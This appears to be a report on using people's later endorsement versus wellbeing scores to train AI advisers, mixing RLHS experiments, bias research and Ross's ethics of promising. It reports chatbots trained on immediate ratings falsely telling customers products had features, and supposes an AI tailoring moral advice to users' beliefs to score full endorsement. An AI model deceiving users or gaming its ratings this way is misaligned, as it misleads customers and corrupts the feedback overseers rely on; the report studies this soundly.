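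They also show mathematically why more hindsight is better. Suppose that each month counts for a fraction γ as much as the month before, and that the value of a month can vary by at most R. After N months of hindsight, the unseen future can change the comparison between two advisers by at most:

**γᴺ⁺¹ × R ÷ (1 − γ)**

If γ is 0.9, the largest possible difference over the whole future is 10R. One month of hindsight leaves up to 8.1R of it unseen, and twelve months leave up to 2.5R. A year is a long time to wait for a rating, but if Ana has taken on the rest of a childhood, up to a quarter of what matters could still lie ahead. (The choice of 0.9 is only for illustration.)

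To check the chatbots' advice, Liang and colleagues calculated a "true utility" for each customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,807 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one was $1,475 would score 0.82.

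When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a small language model from Meta, on immediate ratings, simulated customers' satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. But their true utility was −0.71, because the chatbot often told them that products had features they lacked. Training with hindsight reduced satisfaction to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18. When the researchers used Llama-2-7B itself to simulate the outcomes, true utility was still 0.12. Tests on restaurant recommendations and online courses showed the same pattern.

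These gains came from *partial hindsight*, in which the rater learns only about the product that the customer bought. With *full hindsight*, which Liang and colleagues call "oracle" hindsight, the rater also learns about the alternatives. In one of their examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for $950 and another for $770, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it, and its racks were adjustable. A rater who saw only this outcome would have no reason to object, even though the customer spent $180 more than necessary.

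Ana has only partial hindsight, because she never sees how the year would have gone if she had said no. Perhaps the boy's aunt would have taken him in and they would have been very happy. A simulation could show her such a year, but it would be far less reliable than a list of dishwashers and their prices.

The researchers also tested their method on 200 people recruited online. Each participant got one of ten shopping tasks and a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B, trained either on immediate ratings or with partial hindsight. At the end of the conversation, the two chatbots got almost the same average rating out of 5, 3.74 for immediate training and 3.69 for hindsight training. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and participants rated the service again. The average fell to 2.65 for immediate training but barely changed for hindsight training, at 3.71. Average true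 utility was −0.16 with immediate training and 0.43 with hindsight training. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% with immediate training and 23% with hindsight training.

This is good evidence that immediate ratings can reward false reassurance, and that learning the outcome can expose it. Learning the outcome could also help raters judge moral advice when an adviser gets the consequences wrong. If an adviser had promised Ben that his partner would be grateful, a rater who saw the partnership end would rate that advice lower.

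But in the shopping tasks, researchers told participants which features they needed, and a television either had them or didn't. The mathematical argument also assumes that a person's values are fixed. Suppose two raters watch the same simulation of Ana's year. One thinks that a promise to a dying friend is binding, and the other thinks that nobody can promise away years of their life. They could agree on every fact about the year and still give opposite ratings, because knowing the outcomes doesn't settle a disagreement about what is right.

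Designers of recommender systems had an earlier version of the same idea, sometimes called the regret test, in which they consider whether people will later regret what a product got them to do. The monthly review that Stray and colleagues proposed in 2021 applies that test by asking users directly. Its advantage is that users judge a month they have lived through, whereas a simulated outcome can arrive within seconds.

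### When a language model does the looking back

In most of the RLHS experiments, the rater was another language model, Llama-3.1-70B. It was a good stand-in for human shoppers. Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of shopping conversations, and the model's choice matched the majority's for all ten.

The model may be a worse stand-in for someone looking back on a long and mixed experience. In a small experiment posted on a forum in 2026, the same model was shown pairs of conversations in which a user had scolded it, and asked which had been better to go through. Within each set, the first nine turns were identical and the last four differed. In the comparisons it answered consistently, the model always chose conversations that ended with an apology and praise, and never chose those that ended with more scolding.

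The order of events seemed to matter as well as their content. In one case, the experimenter moved the scolding to the end and left the turns otherwise unchanged. The total of the model's turn-by-turn ratings rose from 48.4 to 52.8, but the model still preferred the version that ended in praise.

This result is only suggestive, since the experiment used one writing task and three sets of insults. The model also gave a consistent answer in only 55 of 84 comparisons when the experimenter swapped the order of the two conversations. Still, developers can check for a similar effect in their own simulations. If a simulated year of Ana's life ends with the boy's birthday instead of a sleepless night, a model acting as the rater might endorse the advice more strongly, even though the year as a whole was the same.

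### Judging the advice by its results

One error people make when they look back is outcome bias, or judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions.

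Success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 across all the matched cases. Seven of the eight students the researchers asked said outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias too.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one outcome, so nobody could keep their ratings consistent by remembering an earlier answer. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The effect is large, but it comes from a single medical story about a stranger.

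The replication also found that most participants thought outcomes *should* count. Only 44 said outcomes definitely or probably shouldn't, and even they gave higher ratings after success (1.71 compared with 0.96). So adding "given what was known at the time" to a question may not be enough, because many people will have to set aside something they consider relevant, and those who agree with the instruction may still fail to follow it.

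How people judge a decision can also depend on how the rejected option turned out. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 40 people rated gambling decisions from −30 to 30. On average, they rated a decision to turn down a gamble about 5 points higher if the gamble would have paid less than the safe option than if it would have paid more. Ana doesn't know how the boy would have done without her, but she may imagine it. If she pictures him miserable in a care home, her decision will look better to her than if she pictures him settled with his aunt.

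Outcome bias would lower Ana's endorsement if she thinks mainly about her own hard year, and raise it if she thinks about how well the boy is doing. It would lower Ben's, since the most obvious result of his confession was the end of the partnership. When people judge advice mainly by what it did for them, endorsement becomes more like a second measure of wellbeing and loses much of its usefulness.

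### Thinking that the result was obvious

A related error is hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out see that result as having been more likely than it seemed beforehand. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. Similarly, people told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory about 38%, compared with about 21% among those who didn't know the result. In later experiments, he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the result, and the bias remained.

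FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's study and two failures. The success, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), had 890 participants and closely followed the experiment in which people try to ignore what they know. One of the failures, a preregistered 2025 replication called *Hindsight Bias*, concluded that the original study had low replicability. Evidence for the bias also comes from a 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, which pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. I think it's safer to expect a moderate bias than one as large as the 23-point jump in the original.

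Hindsight bias would make the exhaustion look foreseeable to Ana. She might rate the advice lower because the adviser "should have known", even if nobody could have. If the year had gone well, she might credit the adviser with wisdom for a lucky guess.

When Ana gets the advice, a researcher could ask her to write down what she expects and how likely she thinks the main risks are, then show her the note a year later. The note would be more reliable than her memory, because people who learn the facts tend to recall their earlier judgements as closer to those facts than they were, as *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* explains.

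### Remembering the choice as better than it was

Memory can also favour whatever a person chose. In 2000, the psychologists Mara Mather, Eldar Shafir and Marcia Johnson had people choose between pairs of options, such as two job candidates or two blind dates, each with good and bad features. Later they showed people the features again and asked which option each had belonged to. People tended to credit good features to the option they had chosen and bad ones to the option they had rejected. This tendency disappeared in a later study, in which the same researchers assigned the options.

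Choice-supportive memory would make Ana more likely to endorse the advice. She may remember her reasons for keeping the promise and forget how strong the reasons for saying no had seemed. The effect might be weaker if she feels that the adviser made the decision for her. If so, a year later she could rate an adviser who left the choice to her more favourably than one who told her what to do, even if their advice was equally good. But the experiments used imaginary choices, so the effect could be quite different for someone who has spent a year giving care.

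### Needing the sacrifice to have been worth it

People may also value something more because they suffered for it. In 1959, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills invited 63 women to join a discussion group about sex. To get in, some had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to the experimenter, some read much milder words, and the rest read nothing. All then listened to a deliberately dull recording about the sexual behaviour of animals, which they thought was the group's discussion. The women who took the embarrassing test gave the discussion an average total rating of 97.6, compared with 81.8 after the mild test and 80.2 after none.

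Aronson and Mills explained this as effort justification. Someone who has gone through a lot to get something dull can feel better about it by deciding that it wasn't so dull. In 1966, Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson found a similar effect using electric shocks as the entry test. But these experiments were small, and cognitive dissonance, the broader theory behind them, has had mixed results in recent replications.

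Effort justification would raise Ana's endorsement, and would raise it more the harder her year was. This is a problem because promises that are hard to keep are where endorsement is supposed to provide information that a wellbeing score can't. The same hard year could also lower her endorsement through outcome bias, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. It is also unclear whether effort justification applies to her case, since the women in the experiment suffered to get something for themselves, while Ana did it for her friend and his son.

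A researcher could partly check for these errors by showing Ana's written record to people who had made no sacrifice. Half would read only up to the day she decided, and the other half would also read about the year that followed. Any difference between the two groups' verdicts would show how much knowing the outcome affects readers' judgment. If Ana is much more positive than the readers who know how her year went, making the choice and the sacrifice may have influenced her view. Or she may have learned something about the boy and what she owed his father that the record doesn't convey.

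## Whether endorsement captures the worth of honesty and promise-keeping

Ana owes her friend the care of his son because she promised to provide it, long before she had any reason to consult an adviser. That obligation doesn't depend on how her year went. A wellbeing survey can't measure it, because the survey records only how she is doing now.

A hypothetical case shows what the survey misses. Another woman, Carla, has a neighbour who falls ill and can't look after his disabled son, and her adviser tells her she has to take the boy in. She does, and her year is the same as Ana's in every detail, including the fall in life satisfaction from 7 to 5. But Carla never promised anything. Most people would say she was generous and could have left the boy to his aunt without wronging anyone, so her adviser was mistaken to say she had to take him. Ana's adviser gave the same advice and, on the usual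 view of promises, was right. Both advisers get −2 when scored by the recipient's wellbeing.

Wellbeing scores can reflect the worth of keeping a promise by accident. If Ana had refused, guilt might have lowered her satisfaction to 4, and the advice to keep her word would look good because it left her at 5. But that result depends on her conscience. Someone who breaks promises without guilt would have stayed at 7, so an adviser trained on wellbeing would learn to hold only conscientious people to their word. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, allowed that Plato might be correct that a just person never loses happiness in the long run. He thought this had no bearing on whether an act is right, because much of our duty consists in respecting other people's rights and interests, whatever the consequences for ourselves.

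Ben made no explicit promise to own up to mistakes, but Ross thought of honesty as a kind of promise-keeping. He argued that anyone who enters a conversation, or writes a book presented as history, implicitly promises not to lie. A business's account books are also presented as true, and Ben's partner relies on them. If Ben was careless and the mistake cost his partner money, he also has what Ross called a duty of reparation. Either way, he owes his partner the confession, and his own lower satisfaction can't show whether he owed it.

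### Counting everyone's wellbeing

The obvious fix is to add up the wellbeing of everyone the decision affected. If Ana lost 2 points while her friend and his son gained 3 each, the total rose by 4 and her adviser deserves credit. This fits consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on how good its consequences are. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, count only wellbeing. Ross's main opponent, the philosopher G. E. Moore, also counted other good things but agreed that the right act is the one that produces the most good.

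Ross tested this view by supposing that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for the promisee, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone to whom you have promised nothing. All the other consequences are equally good. *ROSS, William David (1877-1971)* gives the example of Ted, who has promised to help Ed with his harvest, then finds that he could do one more unit of good by helping Belinda with hers. If only the total matters, Ted should help Belinda. Ross thought that hardly anyone would agree, and that only a much larger difference could justify breaking the promise.

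It doesn't help to give the promisee's wellbeing special attention. In another version of the example, some other act would do the promisee himself 1,001 units of good instead of the 1,000 he was promised. Ross still thought it was not obvious that one should choose the other act. Ana might have found a boarding school that would have made her friend's son very slightly happier than living with her did. But her friend was counting on her to care for the boy, as she had said she would.

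Ross didn't think we must always keep our promises. He would miss a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident. He explained that a promise creates a *prima facie duty*, a consideration that makes an act our duty unless something weightier opposes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls this concept the most innovative element of his theory. We can also have prima facie duties to repair wrongs we have done, return favours, avoid injuring people and do good where we can. Ross offered no formula for weighing these duties against each other.

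No study could reproduce the comparison of 1,000 with 1,001 units of good, and Ross himself doubted that anyone could confidently measure good this way. The example only makes every other difference small enough for the promise to decide the matter. It also depends on readers sharing his reaction. Ross said he could not prove that a promise creates a claim on the person who made it, and could only ask people who don't see this to reflect again.

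### What consequentialists can reply

A common reply is that the other consequences are never really equal, because keeping a promise strengthens people's trust in promises and breaking one weakens it. Suppose the effect on trust is worth 5 units in each direction:

| | Keep the promise | Break the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate good | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Effect on trust | +5 | −5 |
| Total | 1,005 | 996 |

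Once the effect on trust is counted, keeping the promise does more good. Ross replied that if breaking it would do 1,011 units of immediate good, its total would be 1,006, one unit more than keeping it, and the consequentialist must again recommend breaking it. However large the effect on trust is, some amount of immediate good would just exceed it. Ross also suspected that his opponents greatly exaggerated how much a single broken promise affects general trust.

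That answer works against the claim that trust fully explains why promises bind, but it doesn't show that trust is unimportant in practice. In a small town where everybody knows what Ana promised, breaking the promise could damage trust considerably. To measure that damage, researchers would need to know how much less her friend and everyone else who heard the story relied on other people's word afterwards, and what they lost as a result. Ana's own scores would reflect, at most, how much a bad reputation harmed her.

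Breaking a promise does not weaken trust if nobody finds out. Ross imagined two men dying together, alone, and asked whether one could break a promise to the other because doing so would not affect general confidence. He thought that anyone who said yes had not reflected on what a promise is.

Promises to the dead raise the same problem in a more common form. Suppose Ana promises a friend that she will bring up his son if he dies. Nobody else hears the promise, and he dies a week later. If she breaks it, nobody surveyed will report feeling let down. A desire theorist about wellbeing could say that she has still harmed him, since he wanted her to bring up his son and she didn't, but he can't report that harm in a survey.

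Some consequentialists accept that such a promise should be broken. In 1956, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart described a man who promises a dying friend on a desert island that he will give the friend's money to a jockey club. Nobody else knows about the promise, and after his rescue the man could give the money to a hospital, which would do more good with it. Smart argued that a consistent utilitarian should favour the hospital, though he was fairly sure he himself would keep the promise out of habit. On this view, we are not bound by a duty that does nobody any good, and our discomfort at breaking it comes from a habit that is useful in ordinary cases.

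Smart's view is hard to refute, because an opponent can appeal only to the sense that the dead man still has a claim, which Smart has already explained as a habit. But applying the view to Ana would require knowing what the boy's life would have been like elsewhere, what else she would have done with the year, and how breaking her word would have changed her character. Ross thought that even a reasonably conclusive study of whether right acts do the most good would have to trace the effects of many kinds of acts far into the future, including effects on people only indirectly involved, and he knew of nobody who had tried. Ana's scores cover one person for one year, under one of the two options.

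Rule-consequentialists ask which rules would do the most good if people generally accepted them, and judge each act by those rules instead of comparing it with the alternatives one by one. A rule of keeping promises except to prevent something very bad would probably do more good than a rule of breaking them whenever one expects to do slightly more good, because people misjudge the benefits in their own favour. This supports Ross's view that one should keep a promise that would produce 1,000 units of good even if another act would produce 1,001. It also gives a good reason to keep promises to the dead, since a dying man can take comfort in a promise about his son only if survivors generally keep such promises.

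An experiment to test this would have to assign different rules to whole communities, since much of the benefit comes from people being able to rely on one another. The randomised trial of advice to confess described earlier would miss that benefit, because both groups live among the same neighbours with the same expectations. Ana's score is even less informative, because it measures only what one person lost by following the rule on one occasion.

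A consequentialist can also count breaking a promise as bad in itself. If it is worth −50, breaking the promise in Ross's example produces 951 units instead of 1,001, so keeping it is better. But this gives up the repair, since the 50 units aren't part of anyone's wellbeing and no survey could measure them. It also implies that Ana should break her promise if that would stop two strangers from breaking equally serious ones, though she might reasonably answer that the promise she has to keep is her own.

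These replies make a strong case that keeping promises usually does the most good, and they may well support the advice Ana got. But Ross's example separates the promise from the good that keeping it does, and adding up wellbeing scores cannot show whether the promise matters apart from that good.

### What Ana can take into account

When asked whether she was right, Ana can think about the promise itself. Ross observed that an ordinary person who keeps a promise out of duty thinks much more of the past than of the future. Ana can consider how seriously she meant her promise, whether her friend turned down another guardian because of it, and whether he would have released her had she asked. She can weigh these against her tiredness and the boy's happiness. Her answer could in principle reflect everything Ross thought relevant.

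Carla's answer could differ from Ana's for the right reason. She might say that she's glad she helped but that the adviser had no business telling her she had to. Since the two women have had the same year, with the same effects on everyone, only the promise explains the difference. (Surveys of whistleblowers put similar questions to people whose honesty cost them their jobs.)

Ana can weigh the promise, but she may not have done so. She might say yes because she has grown fond of the boy, or because the year went better than she feared. A researcher could ask her whether refusing would have been wrong if she had never promised. If Ana says she would then have been free to refuse, the promise probably matters to her verdict. If she says refusing would have been just as wrong, her endorsement may rest on the boy's need, and it provides little evidence about what the promise was worth.

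It would help to ask Ben the same follow-up question, whether he would have owed his partner a confession even if the mistake had cost nobody anything. If he says yes, he values honesty itself, or at least his partner's right to accurate books. If he says no, he probably cares more about the money. His wellbeing score would be the same either way.

### Endorsement depends on the recipient's moral view

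Ana reports what she believes about the promise, and she could be wrong. Ross was confident that we know promises create prima facie duties, but he thought our judgements about what to do in a particular case were never more than considered opinions. He called them "highly fallible", but thought they were the only guide we have. An endorsement is one of these judgements, because it is about a particular promise and the reasons for breaking it.

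Recipients with different moral theories can give opposite answers about the same facts, as the raters of a simulated year can. According to Ross, Immanuel Kant held that duties such as keeping promises and telling the truth must never be broken for the sake of duties such as relieving distress. Suppose a Kantian and a utilitarian have each made Ana's promise, kept it on the same advice and had the same year. Both then learn that the boy's aunt would have made everyone slightly better off overall. The Kantian says the advice was right, and the utilitarian says it was wrong.

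An adviser's endorsement rate therefore depends partly on who its recipients are. Two advisers might both tell everyone in this position to keep the promise. If 80 of the first adviser's 100 recipients are Kantians and the rest are utilitarians, 80% will endorse the advice. If the second adviser has 40 Kantians and 60 utilitarians, 40% will. Randomly assigning recipients to advisers would remove the gap on average, and so would comparing only recipients who gave similar answers to a set of moral questions beforehand.

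Neither method removes the incentive to match advice to the recipient. An AI system that can identify Kantians from a conversation could tell them to keep the promise and tell utilitarians to break it. Every recipient would endorse the advice, and the system would score 100% without having to flatter anyone or change anyone's mind. But the promisees all made the same arrangements because of the same promise, and whether they got what they were promised would depend on the promisor's moral theory.

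Advice that helps people act on their own convictions has some merit. A utilitarian who asks what her principles imply deserves an accurate answer and would rightly resent a lecture from a Kantian. But Ana asked whether she really had to keep her promise, and an adviser who only works out what she already believes has not told her whether those beliefs are true.

### What the promisee can judge

Ana's endorsement, like her wellbeing score, leaves out her friend. Ross objected that Moore's theory treats our neighbours only as people we might benefit, when they may also be our promisees, creditors, spouses or friends. Feedback collected only from Ana has a similar fault, since it gives her friend no say in whether she did right by him.

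Her friend has two advantages as a judge: he knows what he took the promise to mean, and he can release Ana from it. Perhaps he wanted his son to stay out of an institution and never expected Ana to do every bath and school run herself, in which case she could have accepted far more help. If he tells her in March that his sister will take the boy, Ana no longer owes him the care, even if she feels strongly that she should carry on. Neither Ana nor the adviser can release her, so an adviser that never suggested asking him would have missed the simplest way for her to be free of the promise.

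Ben's partner can judge part of the confession's worth better than Ben can. He knows whether he was about to borrow money relying on the accounts, and whether he would rather have been told. He can also forgive the mistake, which Ben can't do for him. If he says after the firm has closed that he is grateful Ben told him, that is some reason to think the advice was good, even if Ben wishes he had kept quiet.

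But promisees aren't neutral. Ana's friend gets years of care for his son, so he has a strong reason to say she was right, and he may not know what she gave up. Ben's partner may be so angry about the mistake that he thinks badly of everything Ben did afterwards, including the confession. People affected by a decision also don't always have the same standing as a promisee. The boy's aunt may have strong views about where he should live, but Ana promised her nothing. The boy knows better than anyone whether he was happy with Ana. That bears on whether she should have kept the promise, but it doesn't settle what she owed his father.

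If the promisee is dead, his son or a close friend might know what he would have said, but neither has the authority to release Ana from the promise. An adviser that learned only from people who can still answer would gradually come to give promises to the dead less weight, because the dead can't object when those promises are broken.

### Being sorry without having been wrong

Even if Ana is the right person to ask, we can mistake her feelings about the year for her verdict on it. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over and kills a child. A passer-by would regret the death too, but only the driver can feel what Williams called *agent-regret*, because he was the one who killed the child. We try to comfort the driver by telling him it wasn't his fault, but we would think less of him if he accepted that too readily.

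A person can feel agent-regret without thinking that they should have acted differently. Suppose Ana has a teenage daughter who got much less of her attention during the year. Ana can be deeply sorry about that, in a way nobody else could be, because her choice caused it. She can also think that it would have been wrong to refuse the boy. Her regret about her friend's illness is not agent-regret, because she had no part in it.

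Ross noticed something similar in people who rightly break a promise. He thought that someone who misses an appointment to help an accident victim should feel no shame or repentance, but will feel compunction and recognise a duty to make it up to the promisee. So the man who broke a promise to his sister and went abroad might feel bad about it for years, and send her money, without making the further judgement that his choice was wrong.

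A single question about regret can't distinguish people who are sorry about what a promise cost their families from people who think they should not have kept it. Suppose 100 people followed advice to keep a burdensome promise, 60 are sorry about what it did to their families, and 15 think they should have broken it. If asked "Do you regret it?", all 60 might say yes, which would make the advice look bad. Asking separately whether they are sorry about any of the effects and whether they should have decided differently would show that only 15 reject the advice.

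Agent-regret can affect wellbeing scores too. If Ana is thoughtful enough to lie awake over her daughter, her mood suffers and the adviser's wellbeing score drops. Someone who neglected a daughter in the same way and never noticed would score higher. Training a system on Ana's mood would therefore reward it for telling her to stop caring, even though her low mood is not a reason to tell her that.

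### If endorsement is part of wellbeing

So far, this report has treated wellbeing and endorsement as separate measures, but some philosophers think they overlap. Ronald Dworkin defended what he called the endorsement constraint, the view that nothing can make your life better unless you see value in it. Sládeček (2021) explains in *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint* how liberal philosophers use this idea against governments that try to improve people's lives by force. On this view, forcing someone to attend opera can't improve his life if he sees no value in it, however good the opera is, so the policy defeats itself.

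Dworkin also drew on Aristotle's idea that living well includes responding skilfully to one's circumstances. On a view like this, Ana's year might have improved her life because she met a difficult situation well, but only if she recognises that she did. If Ben sees no value in having been honest, his honesty can't have made his life better, although it may still have been his duty.

Endorsement in Dworkin's sense means that Ana sees value in some part of her life, while retrospective endorsement means that she thinks the advice was right. The man who went abroad sees plenty of value in his new job, so Dworkin's constraint lets it count towards his wellbeing, but he still thinks he did wrong by his sister. Endorsement is also only a necessary condition for a good thing to benefit someone, so Carla's approval of her year wouldn't be enough to make it good for her.

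Wilkinson (2003), in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*, rejects the constraint on three grounds. First, people make important mistakes about their lives, and for some kinds of mistake the constraint is either implausible or too narrow to rule out as much paternalism as Dworkin wanted. Second, it has no sensible implications when people change their minds about the value of their lives. Third, Dworkin's main argument for it, which appeals to integrity, does not support his case against paternalism.

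Sládeček reports that the philosopher Thomas Hurka raises a similar objection about mistakes. Kafka and Wittgenstein were dissatisfied with their own major works and held them back from publication, but their low opinion didn't make the works worthless. Hurka prefers a weaker view, that endorsement adds to the value an activity may already have. If he is right, honesty could have improved Ben's life a little even if Ben can't see it, and would have improved it more if he could.

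Ana's case shows why changes of mind are awkward for the constraint. Suppose she sees great value in the year just after it ends, none when she is exhausted four years later, and great value again once the boy has grown up. It would be odd if the same year had made her life better, stopped doing so and then started again. But if only one of her opinions counts, someone has to decide which. According to *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009), Dworkin conceded that later endorsement could sometimes justify paternalism and then tried to put arbitrary limits on which endorsements counted.

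The constraint makes a gap between Ana's two answers harder to interpret for someone choosing a feedback signal. On a hedonist view, her 5 and her "yes" are about different things. If Dworkin is right, her "yes" may partly reflect a benefit that the 5 left out, so a researcher can't treat the whole gap as a sacrifice she made for her friend. None of this changes what she owes her friend. His son benefits from her care, and her promise binds her, whether or not she sees any value in that care.

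### When the later self is better placed to judge

Ana's endorsement is evidence that the advice was right only if she would have been less likely to give it had the advice been wrong. The strength of that evidence follows from a standard rule of probability:

**odds that the advice was right, given a "yes" = odds before × (chance of "yes" if it was right ÷ chance of "yes" if it was wrong)**

Suppose the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong. If people like Ana say yes 90% of the time when the advice was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong, her "yes" raises the chance that it was right to 75%. If they say yes 80% of the time when it was wrong, the chance rises only to about 53%. A Kantian who approves of every promise she keeps would say yes either way, so her endorsement is no evidence of whether this promise was an exception.

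Nobody can calculate these chances for real moral advice, because that would require an independent list of which advice was right. The rule does show that someone's later approval isn't worth more just because it is later or warmer. When Ana took the advice, she presumably thought it was right, and asking her again a year later adds something only if she has become better placed to judge. (Elizabeth Harman has examined a related principle about deferring now to a judgement one expects to make in future.)

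The best reason to trust a later judgement is that the person has learned something that matters to the moral question. Ben might find out that his partner was about to put up his own house as security for a loan to the firm. Ben would then have a stronger reason to think he was right to confess than he had when he confessed. Ana might learn from her friend that he had turned down his sister's offer to take the boy because he trusted Ana's word. Or she might learn that he had said the same things to three other people and hardly remembered his conversation with her, in which case the promise was less serious than she thought.

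Using such facts isn't outcome bias. Ross argued that if he learned all the relevant facts and saw that a different act had been his duty, he would call that act the right one, though he wouldn't blame himself for what he did in ignorance. On his view, Ana can use what she has since learned to judge whether keeping the promise was right. She should leave it out when judging whether the adviser reasoned well from what it knew. Her satisfaction score is a fact of this kind only if the burden itself was heavy enough to outweigh the promise.

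Reflection can also help, even without new facts. Ross compared moral convictions to the observations on which a science rests. He thought we should reject some convictions as illusions, but only when they conflict with others that stand up better to reflection. Suppose Ana says that she was right to keep her promise, and that her sister could have refused in exactly the same position. Unless she can point to a difference between the two of them, she has to give up one of those opinions. If she has noticed the conflict and worked out which she really believes, her answer deserves more weight than it did a year ago.

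Time can also make someone a worse judge. Wilkinson mentions Derek Parfit's example of poets whose judgement of their own work deteriorates over time. If such a poet comes to despise his early poems in old age, that is poor evidence that the poems are bad. Ana might likewise judge her decision well after a few months, when she knows what the care involves and still remembers exactly what she promised, but badly after ten years, when she has forgotten the conversation and resents every evening she gave up. Ben's view, by contrast, may be more reliable once he has spoken calmly with his former partner than in the week the partnership ended.

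## What happens when both are asked about the same costly decisions

Ana's 5 and her "yes" are invented. To find out whether real people's answers diverge as hers do, researchers have to ask the same people how they are doing and whether they stand by a particular decision. Few studies have asked both questions, and none of those below tested moral advice. The study closest to a randomised trial of an adviser used a coin in the adviser's place.

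### Levitt's coin toss

In 2013 the economist Steven Levitt opened a website for people struggling to make a decision. Visitors chose a question, such as whether to quit their job or end a relationship, and watched a simulated coin toss. Heads usually meant they should make the change, and tails meant they should leave things alone for at least two months. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) reports the results of 22,511 usable tosses.

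He surveyed people again after two and six months. Both times he asked how happy they were, on a scale from 1 to 10 according to Levitt (2016), an earlier working paper with the same title. At two months he also asked whether they had made the correct decision, and whether they would make the same one if they could go back in time. These are two of the four questions Ana might answer differently.

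Independent raters had judged how much each kind of decision matters in a person's life. On the important ones, such as jobs, relationships and having children, about 56% of people followed the coin toss, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Heads raised the share who made the change by only 11 percentage points, and Levitt used the encouragement estimator to work out how making the change affected the people the coin had swayed. The table gives his estimates, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

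| Effect of making the change | Important decisions | Less important decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness at two months (1 to 10) | +0.55 (0.50) | −0.07 (0.12) |
| Happiness at six months (1 to 10) | +2.15 (0.65) | −0.08 (0.19) |
| "Correct decision" at two months (0 to 1) | +0.46 (0.09) | +0.29 (0.02) |
| "Same decision again" at two months (0 to 1) | +0.29 (0.08) | +0.22 (0.03) |

On the important decisions, endorsement and happiness both favour making the change, but only if we compare endorsement at two months with happiness at six. At two months, people endorsed the change although they were not clearly happier. By six months they were happier, but nobody asked them again whether they had been right. They may have sensed early that things would improve, or they may have endorsed the change for reasons unrelated to their happiness.

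On the less important decisions, the two measures give different results. People who joined a gym, started volunteering or tried to give up a bad habit because of the coin were not clearly happier at either survey, but were clearly more likely to say they had decided correctly. Dieting was an exception, because it made people happier at two months, though not clearly at six. Trying to break a bad habit is the best example of the difference. Its estimated effect on happiness at two months was −0.33, which could be chance, but its effect on both endorsement questions was clearly positive. According to the friends and relatives Levitt surveyed, only 21% of those who said they had tried had broken the habit by then. People seem to have endorsed the attempt even when it was unpleasant and mostly hadn't worked, which is closer to Ana's position than any of the results on changing jobs.

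Two measures can also have similar averages even when individual people's answers differ. Across all the decisions, happiness at two months correlated at 0.18 with "correct decision" and 0.10 with "same decision again", so it shared about 3% of its variation with the first and 1% with the second. Even the two endorsement questions correlated at only 0.28 with each other. The average score on important decisions was 0.63 for "correct decision" but 0.89 for "same decision again", perhaps because many people weren't sure they had been right but couldn't see themselves choosing differently. Levitt notes that happiness and the decision questions were somewhat more closely related on the important decisions. Still, a developer who trained an adviser on these answers would reward it for largely different conversations depending on which question supplied the score.

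The 2.15-point gain in happiness is probably too large. People who got heads ended up only about 0.24 points happier on average than those who got tails, and the 2.15 figure is correct only if that whole difference comes from the 11% who made a change because of the coin. If getting heads also made people happier in some other way, such as by making them more hopeful about a job they then kept, the true effect of changing is smaller. The same method implies that quitting a job raises happiness by 5.2 points on a ten-point scale (standard error 2.3), which is very hard to believe.

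The participants were also unusual in that most had heard of the site through Freakonomics, Levitt's popular books and podcast, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. People who had obeyed the coin were 5 percentage points more likely than those who hadn't to answer the two-month survey, and 7 points more likely to answer the second survey, judging by their friends' reports.

Someone who has been through a painful break-up might convince themselves that they are happier, much as effort justification would lead Ana to overrate her year. If so, friends should see a smaller difference in happiness between people who made a change and people who didn't. At six months, people who had made an important change rated themselves 1.34 points happier than those who hadn't, and their friends put the gap at 1.41. This is some evidence against self-deception about happiness. The friends'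 ratings are little help in judging endorsement, because Levitt didn't ask them whether the decision had been right, which he says he regrets.

Of these decisions, whether to break up is the closest to a moral question. It accounted for 1,686 of the tosses. By the same method, ending the relationship raised happiness at six months by 2.7 points (standard error 1.3). This figure covers only the people who tossed the coin, since nobody surveyed the partners they left.

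### People who reported wrongdoing at work

Whistleblowers, who report misconduct where they work, are the closest real counterpart to Ben. They usually expose someone else's wrongdoing, whereas he admitted his own mistake. But they too told a truth that many people around them did not want to hear, and many lost their jobs over it.

Donald Soeken, an American social worker who has counselled whistleblowers, surveyed them with his wife Karen in the 1980s. He told OpEdNews that virtually all of them would blow the whistle again. One in five was out of work, 80% said their physical health had worsened, and 86% reported emotional consequences such as depression, isolation and anger. One truck driver said the experience had made him colder and more callous, but he would still do it again.

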